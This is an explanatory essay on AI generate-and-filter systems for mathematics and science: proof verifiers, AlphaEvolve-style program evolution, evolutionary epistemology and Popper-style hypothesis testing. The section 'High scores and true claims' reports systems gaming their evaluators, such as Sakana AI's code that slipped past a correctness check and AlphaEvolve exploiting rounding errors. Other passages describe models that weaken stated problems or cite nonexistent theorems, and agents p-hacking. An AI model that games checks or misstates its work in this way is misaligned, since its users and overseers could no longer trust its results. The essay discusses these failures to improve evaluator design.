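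In November 2026, according to Liu, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It consisted of a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines and a short explanatory note. Nobody could read the whole proof, so confidence in it has to come from independent runs of the proof checker and from people reading the small part of the file that states the theorem and its definitions.

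### A verifier with no observed errors

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a filter that works in ordinary language. Seven experts proposed 18 research projects that, as far as they knew, nobody had solved. QED, a system of several cooperating language-model agents, solved five. In runs where GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and the experts who had proposed the problems agreed with it every time.

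An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of zero, meaning that none of the 17 accepted proofs was wrong. With so small a sample, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 16 percent among accepted proofs, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If 16 percent of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, a sample of 17 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time, because 0.84^17 is about 0.05.

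This calculation treats the 17 proofs as independent. Since QED solved only five projects, several of the proofs were presumably of the same result. If they amount to five independent cases, the upper limit rises to about 45 percent.

Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference from Aletheia. With Aletheia's precision of 31.5 percent, even five correct proofs in a row would occur only about three times in a thousand. Several differences between the studies could matter:

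- QED's verifier accepted 8 percent of candidates, whereas Aletheia's passed answers to 30 percent of its problems, so QED's may have been the stricter filter. An and colleagues' figures do not show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.
- The experts had written the problems themselves and could say what they meant. Aletheia worked from a public list, without the site's definitions.
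- QED used a newer model and revised its proofs over several rounds, so a larger share of its later candidates may have been correct.
- QED's verifier has specific tasks. It compares the problem statement in the proof word by word with the original, checks that cited theorems exist and state what the proof needs, and only then examines each step.

An and colleagues designed these checks in response to errors they had seen. Models sometimes made a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. They often cited nonexistent theorems or misquoted real ones. They also wrote "clearly" at the hardest step and proved easy steps at length. QED therefore now makes the generator mark its key original steps for the verifier to examine.

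The researchers recommend separating the generator from the verifier. In their early trials, too many errors got through even when the same model did both jobs in separate sessions. Yet a single model also filled both roles for the 17 correct verdicts, so a difference between models cannot explain them. The verifier's narrower tasks are a more plausible explanation, but testing it would require running QED and Aletheia on the same problems, which An and colleagues did not do.

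### Proposing errors and confirming them

Nie and colleagues built OSVERIFY for cases where expert time is scarce. It extends the idea of a generation–verification gap to checking itself. A model has to search a whole proof to find an error, but it only has to examine one step to confirm an error that someone has already pointed out. OSVERIFY therefore uses a proposer to find errors and a separate validator to confirm them.

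The proposer splits the proof into two parts and then splits each part again. It looks for possible errors in the whole proof, in each half and in each quarter, with the full text always available. Its purpose is to miss as little as possible, so it raises many false alarms. The validator receives the proof with one suspected error at a time and decides whether the error is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It repeats this judgement 16 times for each suspected error. If p(e) is the share of judgements that call error e serious, the proof's score is

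s = the largest p(e) among all suspected errors.

OSVERIFY rejects the proof if s reaches a chosen threshold. It uses the largest value instead of the average because one serious error invalidates a proof.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVERIFY with voting, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times. They used weaker models to imitate research problems that models can't handle reliably. They set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5 percent of valid proofs. The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs that each method then rejected with the model gpt-oss-120b.

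| Problems | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify (competition-level) | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| First Proof (research-level) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

If 5 percent of the proofs are valid, the First Proof figures mean an expert would read about 9 proofs for each valid one, compared with 14 after voting and 20 with no filter. OSVERIFY also did better than voting on these problems when both used the same amount of computation.

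The exact percentages are less certain than they look because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they reported the results, and they had few valid proofs. Liu, one of OSVERIFY's developers, gives the numbers of valid proofs in the three sets as 50, 37 and 35. A 5 percent limit therefore allowed the loss of only two valid proofs in the first set and one in each of the others. When the researchers allowed no losses, the untrained version rejected no invalid Putnam proofs.

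The Putnam figures have two further weaknesses. The valid proofs were official solutions and the invalid ones came from language models, so a filter might have separated them partly by style. The trained validator's training data also included other Putnam problems. Its gain on the unfamiliar First Proof problems was much smaller, from 58.0 to 62.3 percent.

Nie and colleagues then used OSVERIFY with more powerful models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found a non-trivial mistake in every preprint. Experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the results still appear to be true even though the original proofs were faulty. Since every preprint had a mistake, this test doesn't measure how often OSVERIFY would reject a paper without one.

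Repeating the same kind of check can miss errors. An early draft of a number theory proof by Liu and two co-authors passed 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. OSVERIFY found an error in it using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that the search method matters as well as the model, but it is only one example, chosen by OSVERIFY's developers.

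### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 11 preprints belong to a larger collection that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Liu describes it as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, which an internal model produced after attempting about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts named OpenAI as the author and listed no people. About half were unverified at release.

Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, which together make up 2.4 percent of the collection. That figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the error rate, because readers had had very little time to examine the manuscripts. OSVERIFY found mistakes in all 11 of the preprints it reviewed, which suggests that many more need correction. However, those 11 are not representative, because each made an unusually ambitious claim.

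Formal verification had gone further in some fields than in others. Chen and colleagues counted 121 problems in theoretical computer science, 99 of which already had complete Lean proofs. Their system has since completed proofs for three of the remaining 22, one of which needed about a hundred auxiliary results. It had to reconstruct missing parts of the arguments, so the finished Lean proofs support the theorems even where the original manuscripts had gaps.

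Manuscripts without a Lean proof need human readers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 experts reviewed 39 AI-generated solutions in the second round of First Proof, the project that supplied the research-level problems for OSVERIFY's test. Each solution had two or three referees. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would require about 1,400 to 2,200 referee reports. First Proof's referees also judged originality, citations and clarity, which a proof checker does not assess.

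### Cheap filters before a sound one

Some systems combine both kinds of filter, using fast but fallible checks to decide which candidates are worth trying to prove formally. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the Busy Beaver problem. The problem asks for the most steps that a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can take on a blank tape before halting. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the answer is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, researchers still do not know whether 1,094 of the machines ever halt.

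A short arithmetic rule can sometimes replace millions of steps. Antihydra, a well-known six-state machine, repeatedly reaches tape patterns that two numbers, a and b, describe completely. If b is even, a increases by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2. If b is odd and a is above zero, a decreases by 1 and b becomes 3(b + 1)/2. Starting from (0, 4), the pairs are (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on. Antihydra halts if it ever reaches a pair with a zero and b odd, and nobody knows whether it does.

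The system of Dos Santos and colleagues searches for such rules in four stages:

1. A program runs the machine and compresses its tape into repeated blocks, to find recurring patterns.
2. A Gemini model proposes rules for the patterns and tests them in a simulator.
3. The model writes a proof in ordinary language and revises it in response to separate checks of its correctness and format.
4. An agent translates the proof into Lean.

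The simulator can quickly eliminate a wrong rule before the system tries to prove it. A rule may still pass every simulated case and fail on a later one, and the third-stage review may miss a gap in the proof. Neither mistake can lead the system to accept a false rule, because Lean requires a proof that covers every case. The early filters should be lenient, because a correct rule they reject never reaches Lean, while a wrong rule they pass only wastes computing time.

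For the six-state machines, the system found 50 candidates and proved rules for 25. Other researchers had already studied 14 of those 25, and the other 11 had no documented analysis. Seven of the 11 came from a later run by a general research agent that had access to the earlier results and code, so the four stages alone did not produce all 11.

The specification gap is unusually narrow here because a machine's complete table of rules fits on one line. Lean certified that each of the 11 machines halts exactly when its arithmetic rule reaches a certain kind of value, but whether that ever happens is still an open question. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call the machines "Cryptids", a name Busy Beaver researchers normally reserve for machines whose arithmetic problem is difficult. A Lean proof of the rules does not show how difficult that problem is.

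## How far does the analogy with evolution hold?

In the Busy Beaver system, a simulator quickly eliminated wrong rules, so fewer of them reached the slow test in Lean. The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that all knowledge grows this way, with quick tests standing in for slow ones. In a 1960 article he described the underlying process as *blind variation and selective retention*. An animal or a person tries things without knowing which of them will work, and retains the few that do. The theory is usually called evolutionary epistemology, after his 1974 essay "Evolutionary Epistemology" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge).

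Campbell restated the theory in a paper published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997): a system needs a source of variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way to preserve and reproduce whatever passes. Biologists describe evolution by natural selection in similar terms. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives a summary in which members of a species vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others.

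Campbell argued that attempts to gain new knowledge must be blind, because someone who can correctly foresee that an attempt will succeed is using knowledge they already have. A real gain in knowledge must therefore come from attempts that go beyond what anyone could foresee, and the ones that succeed start out as blind as the ones that fail.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes two projects with this name. One explains how biological evolution produced brains and sense organs. The other uses evolution as a model for how theories change, and is the one relevant to generate-and-filter systems.

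### Tests that stand in for the world

Trial and error is slow and often dangerous, and Campbell proposed that organisms acquire shortcuts that replace some of it, which he called *vicarious selectors*. An animal that can see a wall, for example, discards the route through it without trying it. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference on systems theory, describes a vicarious selector as retained knowledge that screens new attempts before the environment does. Its page *Vicarious Selectors* gives the example of a crystal that acts as a template. The arrangements of molecules that the crystal retains are stable and would have survived without it, but the template speeds up the selection.

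Campbell claimed that earlier rounds of blind variation and selection produced these shortcuts, and that each shortcut also contains a process of the same kind, such as trying out routes in the imagination. A selector can vary and be selected by a slower selector, so selectors form a hierarchy.

DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing system described earlier, has this structure. Experts' scores of proofs were used to train a verifier, and the verifier's scores were used to train the proof generator. Each level substitutes for a slower and more expensive one. A general-purpose language model used as a judge is a less certain example. It acquired most of its abilities by predicting text, so it was shaped mainly by what people write and only indirectly by the world they write about.

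In Campbell's example of radar, a reflection on the screen makes it plausible that an aeroplane is there, though a compact flock of birds might produce a similar one. A detailed pattern makes the aeroplane more plausible still, unless the pattern could have come from the radar equipment itself. Similarly, part of a language model's verdict on an answer comes from the model itself, since Lu and colleagues found that language models accept more wrong answers when the reasoning resembles their own.

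*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) raises a more basic objection. Calling something a vicarious selector assumes that it has the right relation to whatever it stands in for, but Campbell's theory does not explain what that relation is. The paper proposes to explain the relation by how the selector regulates an organism's behaviour and internal state. The objection also matters in practice, because describing a filter as a stand-in for reality is no evidence that it tracks reality.

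### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Two systems from Google DeepMind copy evolution more closely than the systems in earlier sections. Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced FunSearch in December 2023, and Novikov and colleagues introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Both evolve computer programs, and both run a loop like this:

1. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that runs each candidate and gives it a score.
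2. The system chooses some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a modified version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, rejects it if it fails or breaks a rule, and otherwise scores it.
5. High scorers enter the database and can become parents of later programs.

A population that always breeds from its single best member soon consists of near copies. FunSearch therefore divides its programs into separate populations, called islands. It periodically clears the weaker half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes another technique, MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so an unusual program can survive without beating the overall best.

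FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, chosen from a grid in which each coordinate has three possible values. Mathematicians want to know how large one can be. In eight dimensions the largest known had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. It also found better rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best general method needed 49. It also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

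*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Tao and two co-authors, applied AlphaEvolve to a wider range of problems. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), by Wang, Motwani and colleagues, reports that there were 67 problems and that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. The mathematicians mainly used what they call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. Each program gets a fixed amount of time to find the best object it can, and its score depends on that object. One call to the language model therefore yields a long search by an ordinary program, which uses little compute. This is a small version of Campbell's hierarchy, since the inner search tests objects and the outer one tests ways of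 searching.

All these results are constructions, so the cap set proves that the maximum is at least 512 but not that 513 is impossible.

Later systems have applied the method to other problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) searches for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible but no forbidden pattern. It builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, also recombines existing programs, as sexual reproduction recombines genes. Its developers report a good balance of quality and cost with openly available models, but their comparison with AlphaEvolve relies only on AlphaEvolve's published results.

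Other successors let a language model direct the search, whereas in AlphaEvolve a fixed procedure chooses the parent programs and the model only proposes changes. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent runs the whole search and an evaluator scores what it produces. The system periodically clears the agent's working memory, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas. The same paper describes Meta-Harness, which has no rule for choosing parents. Instead, a coding agent reads every earlier version with its score and decides what to change next. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses long-running agents that design and run their own experiments. These systems resemble a researcher with a notebook more than a breeding population, but an external score still determines which results count.

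### What inheritance adds

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of inheritance in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a phrase from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The phrase has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 1.2 × 10^40, possible strings of that length. A program that checked a billion random strings every second would need far longer than the age of the universe to find the phrase.

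Dawkins's program instead made many copies of a random string, with occasional copying errors, kept the copy closest to the target and copied that one in turn. It reached the phrase in 41 to 64 generations in the three runs he reported. A simpler version is easier to analyse. Change one randomly chosen character to a different one, and keep the change unless it reduces the number of correct characters. If m characters are still wrong, the chance of fixing one at the next attempt is (m/28) × (1/26). The average number of attempts from a string with nothing right is therefore

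28 × 26 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ≈ 2,900.

The difference between 2,900 and 10^40 comes entirely from inheritance. Each new string starts with the characters its parent already had right, whereas a random string has to get all 28 right at once.

Plain resampling has variation and selection but no inheritance. Cobbe and colleagues' system wrote 100 solutions to a problem, each independently of the others. In systems that revise a draft after criticism, such as QED, each new draft does inherit from the previous one, though usually along a single line of descent rather than through a population.

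Novikov and colleagues tested how much inheritance matters in AlphaEvolve by removing it. When the language model always received the starting program instead of the best programs found so far, results got worse on both test problems, one about matrix multiplication and the other about touching spheres. Results also got worse when they gave the model less background in the prompt or used only a small model, so inheritance was not the only factor that mattered.

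Dawkins warned that his example is misleading in one respect, because evolution has no distant target. The target also prevents his program from producing new knowledge, because the program must contain the phrase to count the correct letters. FunSearch avoids this problem because its evaluator can count the points in a cap set without being given the largest possible set.

### When the score gives no direction

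Inheritance helps only if a better score means progress toward the target. Suppose the evaluator in Dawkins's example gave credit for complete words but not for single letters. A search that kept correct words and retyped the rest at random would need about 280 billion attempts on average to produce METHINKS, the longest word. If the evaluator gave credit only for the whole phrase, every wrong string would score the same, so keeping one over another would not help, and the search would again need about 10^40 attempts.

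A test of truth usually shows only whether a claim is right or wrong, not how close it is to being right. A wrong birthday is no more nearly true because it shares a digit with the right one. Formal proof has the same difficulty, because a proof checker rejects a proof with one gap whether the proof needs a small repair or can't be repaired at all.

HorizonMath, the set of open problems that Wang and colleagues compiled, contains both kinds of test. Some problems require an object that beats a published record, such as a denser packing, and the program ranks solutions by how much they improve on that record. Others concern whether an object with certain properties exists, and the program returns only yes or no. One such object is a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Counting the pairs of rows that meet this condition would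 give a graded score, but a grid with almost every pair right may still be far from a complete solution.

HorizonMath also includes the exact-formula problems described earlier. Counting matching digits would give a graded score for these, but it would probably be useless, because a formula that is correct to 15 digits may have nothing in common with the exact one.

Even a good graded score can lead a search into a dead end. Campbell discussed this problem in a passage quoted in the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020). His example was Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that keeps any change that makes a formula more similar to the desired result. This rule greatly reduces the searching needed, but it also rules out roundabout proofs in which the formula first becomes less similar. Islands and MAP-Elites are partial remedies because they keep some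 programs that are not currently the best.

A common solution is to use a graded score for guidance and a strict test for acceptance. The Zarankiewicz search scores a grid by its number of ones but accepts only grids without the forbidden pattern.

Discovery is still possible with pass-or-fail tests. GPT-6 Astra resolved five of Erdős's conjectures in Lean without a graded measure of how close it was to a proof. A search by random changes could not have done this. Astra's guesses were much better than random, presumably because it can judge which approaches are promising and because Lean reports where a proof breaks down.

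### Are a language model's guesses blind?

In 1980 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued against evolutionary epistemology because he thought the similarities between biological and scientific development were superficial. Critics most often cite a difference in how variation arises. *Where Guesses Come From* (Stein and Lipton, 1989) sets out this objection before trying to answer it. The chance that a mutation occurs doesn't depend on whether it would help the organism, but scientists form hypotheses in response to the problem at hand. If hypotheses were random, an astronomer's conjecture would be about astronomy only by extraordinary luck.

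The difference is even clearer when a language model makes the changes. AlphaEvolve's model bases its changes on an expert's instructions and successful earlier programs. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that also searches the internet before it writes code, a step with no equivalent in biological evolution. The paper reports clear improvements over evolution without this research.

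Campbell could reply that "blind" never meant random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell's 1960 article neither required random variation nor cited Darwin. Simonton, who became the theory's best-known advocate in psychology, admits that his earlier papers caused some of the confusion by treating "blind" and "random" as equivalent and calling the theory Darwinian. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that the person has no adequate reason beforehand to expect success, but the new word never caught on.

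Simonton now defines blindness with three numbers between 0 and 1. Let p be the initial probability that a person produces an idea, u its usefulness, and v how well the person knows that usefulness in advance. Then

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), and sightedness = p × u × v.

The closer v is to zero, the blinder the idea. Someone who applies the quadratic formula is fully sighted, because they think of it at once, it works, and they know it will. When James Watson was fitting together cardboard models of the four DNA bases, he knew one of four possible arrangements was correct, so v was about a quarter for each. An idea can be partly blind and partly sighted. For example, if p and v are both 0.5 and u is 1, creativity and sightedness both equal 0.25.

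On this definition, many of a language model's proposals are blind, though none is random. The model may write a sensible program and give its reason for doing so, but neither the model nor anyone else can predict whether the program will beat the record until the evaluator has run it. However, the definition makes Campbell's claim hard to dispute. Simonton counts an idea as creative only if its usefulness is surprising, so every highly creative idea is blind by definition. He acknowledges that this can make the theory look like a tautology, but thinks it still makes predictions that could fail. *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* accepts blind variation as an analytical truth about evolution, but questions how much it helps explain the detailed causes of cultural change.

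Stein and Lipton give a more substantial reply. They accept that rules of thumb guide scientists' guesses, but argue that most of these rules are themselves earlier guesses that survived. They compare the rules to a half-formed wing, which could not have evolved for flight but may have helped an animal trap insects. Scientists likewise adapt methods that worked on old problems. On this view, guided guesses rest on earlier guesses, going back eventually to an unguided one.

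The reply has some force when applied to language models, because much of a model's skill comes from text in which people recorded what had worked after trying many things that had not. The training process is harder to fit into the scheme. The training program calculates how to change each of the model's internal numbers to reduce its error, then changes them all a little in that direction, rather than producing random variants of the model and keeping the best. In *Without Miracles*, Gary Cziko defends Campbell's theory against the charge of tautology by noting that a gain in knowledge without selection would refute it, and training by calculated adjustment may be such a case.

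Even if people discovered this training method by trial and error, as a defender could answer, we can infer little from that history about whether the training itself works by selection. Stein and Lipton reject a similar defense of the theory that human thought is blind. Some people argue that thought is blind because blind evolution produced the brain, but by that reasoning the theory would also be true of creatures whose every belief was inborn.

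This debate is useful to someone building a system because it shows that guiding the generator has a drawback as well as a benefit. A trained generator produces good candidates far more often than a random one, which makes filtering practical. But its guidance consists of partial truths, as Campbell said of Logic Theorist's rule, and these exclude some unusual solutions along with the useless ones.

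### High scores and true claims

Program search preserves whatever scores well, just as natural selection preserves whatever leaves more offspring. In the cap set problem, the score matches the truth because a set of 512 points that passes an exact check is a cap set of that size. If the evaluator has a flaw, however, a false result can score well, and a long search is an effective way to find such flaws.

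Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who applied AlphaEvolve to many problems, gave an example on his blog in November 2025. He and his colleagues had asked for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Because computers round decimals, their evaluator accepted distances that differed very slightly. AlphaEvolve then produced shapes with many corners in almost the same place. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or scores that assume the worst case within the rounding error, and reports that making an evaluator safe takes considerable human effort.

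The Japanese company Sakana AI had a more public failure in February 2025. It announced that an evolutionary system had written graphics-chip code that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside users soon found that some of the code did not do the required calculation. The company acknowledged that the system had produced code that avoided the correctness check through a flaw in the evaluation program.

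Such cases are older than language models. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected many of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, an evolutionary program called GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. A later section covers similar failures that occur when a model is trained on a flawed score.

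Philosophers have made the same point about natural selection and human beliefs. Stephen Stich argued in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) that selection can favour a less accurate way of forming beliefs when some errors are much more harmful than others. Suppose an animal comes across 1,000 berries, 50 of them poisonous. Rejecting a harmless berry means missing one meal, and eating a poisonous one does as much harm as missing 50. An accurate animal that misjudges 10 poisonous berries and 10 harmless ones loses the equivalent of 510 meals. A cautious animal that misjudges 1 poisonous berry and 200 harmless ones loses the equivalent of only 250, even though it has about ten times as many false beliefs.

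Alvin Plantinga drew a much stronger conclusion in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). Natural selection acts on behaviour, and many combinations of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour. He imagines a man who would like a tiger to eat him but runs away from every tiger he meets, because he thinks some other tiger is a better prospect. The man survives even though his beliefs are false. Plantinga argues that if unguided evolution alone produced human minds, the probability that they are reliable is low or impossible to estimate. People who believe this account of their origins would then have reason to distrust all their beliefs, including their belief in the account itself.

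Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober replied in 1998 that a trait's chance of evolving depends on which variants actually occur, as well as on how useful they would be. Zebras run from predators instead of shooting them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better. Similarly, we can describe a harmful desire and a false belief that cancel each other out, but this does not show that such a pair was ever available for selection. This reply is less reassuring about program search, because code that exploits an evaluator is often short and easy for a language model to write.

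Another reply is that true beliefs are useful in more situations. Plantinga's man would be in trouble if he used his belief about tigers for something else, such as warning a child. A false belief that serves one purpose by luck is unlikely to serve many others. This suggests that evaluators could use many different tests, which would leave a candidate fewer ways to pass without being correct. GenProg's empty list would have failed a second test that compared the number of items before and after sorting.

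Campbell's view lies between these positions. In *Evolution and Cognition* he treats beliefs about ordinary visible objects as reasonably well justified, because eyes that regularly misled their owners in dangerous ways would not have survived, and because the objects themselves help to determine what people see. But he adds that the world is never the only selector. Killer whales and sharks have similar shapes partly because the same laws of fluid motion apply to both, but their different ancestors and their shared need for speed have also shaped them. Scientific beliefs also survive partly for reasons unrelated or opposed to truth, such as a community's need to stay together. In a generate-and-filter system, a judge's preference for confident or familiar prose would likewise select claims for reasons other than truth.

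### Selection as a reason for belief

In the abstract of *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell call variation and selection the form of explanation best suited to cases of fit. It can explain how an unreliable generator ends up with a program that fits its task better than anything people had written. It explains Tao's nearly coinciding corners equally well, because surviving candidates fit whatever selected them, which in that case was the evaluator.

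For this reason Campbell came to think that comparing science with biological evolution does nothing to justify scientific beliefs. He cites the biologist John Maynard Smith, who noticed that an evolutionary explanation of why members of a research group cooperate would apply equally to a religious sect. Campbell had noticed the same thing about the small Appalachian churches some of his relatives attended, whose doctrines also varied, spread and split into new branches. Languages evolve too, but Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, and Romanian would work just as well there with a few extra words for harvesting cork. He concluded that if people can often trust scientists, it is because particular and fragile social arrangements reward honest reporting.

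Stein and Lipton borrow a confidence trick from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to show how blind guessing can look like foresight. A swindler writes to 1,024 gamblers, telling half that a team will win next week and the other half that it will lose. He then writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and divides them in the same way. After ten weeks, one gambler has seen ten correct predictions in a row and is ready to pay for the eleventh, which has an even chance of being right. The trick also shows that surviving many tests means little to someone who does not know how many candidates started out.

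How much the number of candidates matters depends on the test. If a system tries a million hypotheses against a small set of noisy measurements, some false ones will pass by luck, so a reader needs to know how many were tried. FunSearch also tried a very large number of programs, but this casts no doubt on its cap set, because anyone can recheck the 512 points and get the same answer.

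## Do automated tests of hypotheses do what Popper described?

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) described science as a cycle of conjectures and refutations, in which scientists guess at a theory, derive predictions from it, and discard it if the predictions fail. The cycle resembles Campbell's variation and selection, but Popper had a more definite view of what a theory's survival of these tests shows. Several recent systems for testing hypotheses follow his ideas, including one that researchers at Stanford and Harvard named POPPER.

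### Conjectures and corroboration

Popper began with a problem that David Hume had raised in the eighteenth century. When people use *induction*, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, they assume that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones. Experience cannot justify this assumption, because any argument from experience already relies on it. Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* recounts how Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but looked for ways to keep induction. Popper concluded that science must work without it.

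Popper thought it could, because a theory must be false if an observation it implies turns out false, but may still be false if the observation turns out true. For example, one white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens proves it. As Buchholz and Raidl (2022) explain in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Popper did not think one odd observation was enough, since it might come from a faulty instrument. He required a reproducible effect, though he never fully specified what counts as one.

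Popper also wanted conjectures to be risky. In *Conjectures and Refutations* he wrote that a successful prediction counts in a theory's favour only if we would have expected something else without the theory. His example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted how much the sun would bend passing starlight. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919 and could have found a different amount.

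Simple claims are easier to refute than complicated ones. Three measurements can refute the claim that two quantities are related by a straight line, but it takes at least four to refute the claim that they are related by a parabola. Every straight line is also a limiting case of a parabola, so the simpler claim cannot be more probable. Popper therefore preferred conjectures that were improbable before testing.

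Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests *corroborated*. The word describes only how the theory has done so far, and doesn't imply that it will pass the next test. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he denied that successful tests could establish a theory as true "or even as merely 'probable'". So he would have objected to treating a filter's precision as the probability that a particular theory it accepted is true.

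### Why designers of AI systems like the idea

For Popper, it does not matter where a conjecture comes from. He said in a radio interview that philosophers learned from Einstein's example that science consists of "bold speculative guesses controlled by merciless criticism". A language model that guesses freely fits this description well, as long as something else supplies the criticism.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, start from Popper's criterion and propose that each claim an AI agent derives from existing data should come with a record of the best attempts to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took time, but an agent that can produce an analysis with little time or effort can look for its weaknesses just as easily.

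To show why the rule matters, they gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite instructions. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relation. Both succeeded with analyses that a researcher could defend. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no difference. However, the second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one the first agent found. Its margin of error included the first agent's estimate, so the results do not contradict each other.

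The first agent's result was still not a risky prediction, because the agent could keep changing the analysis until it got the desired answer. Statisticians call this p-hacking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard.

Language models often propose Popper's method. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) gave a call for papers on AI agents for science to systems that generate research ideas, and six of the systems proposed some version of an agent that tries to falsify its own hypothesis. This agreement is a bad sign because Popper's method needs bold guesses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers also proposed similar hypotheses in two natural sciences.

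### How POPPER works

Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues (2025) describe POPPER in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. It takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The *null hypothesis* is that the gene does not regulate it. The user chooses α, the highest acceptable chance of validating a hypothesis when its null hypothesis is true. POPPER then repeats five steps:

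1. A design agent proposes a test of something measurable, such as whether two genes tend to be active in the same tissues. It sees a description of each data table and the results of earlier tests. It does not see the data for the new test, so it cannot choose a test because it already knows the result.
2. A relevance checker scores how well the test bears on the main hypothesis. If the gene does not regulate interleukin-2, the effect that the test looks for should be absent. POPPER discards tests that score too low.
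3. An execution agent writes and runs a program that returns a p-value. This is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the effect is absent.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis that it can multiply across tests.
5. If the product of all the e-values so far reaches 1/α, POPPER declares the hypothesis validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a set limit.

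The conversion to e-values is needed because repeated testing creates false alarms. Five independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, have a 41 percent chance of producing at least one. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. POPPER uses the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The published example fits κ = 1/2, which gives e = 0.5/√p.

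A gambling analogy helps explain why multiplying e-values is safe. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets all their money against the null hypothesis on each test. Each test multiplies the money by its e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable on average, whatever the earlier results were, so the gambler's expected total never exceeds one dollar. The chance of ever reaching ten dollars is then at most one in ten, because a higher chance would push the expected total above one dollar. This holds even if the gambler decides after each test whether to continue. With α = 10 percent, POPPER therefore stops when the product reaches 10.

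Under the formula with κ = 1/2, a test adds to the evidence only if its p-value is below 0.25. A single test is enough if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. Three tests with p-values of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, would also be enough, since each has an e-value of 2.24 and their product is 11.2.

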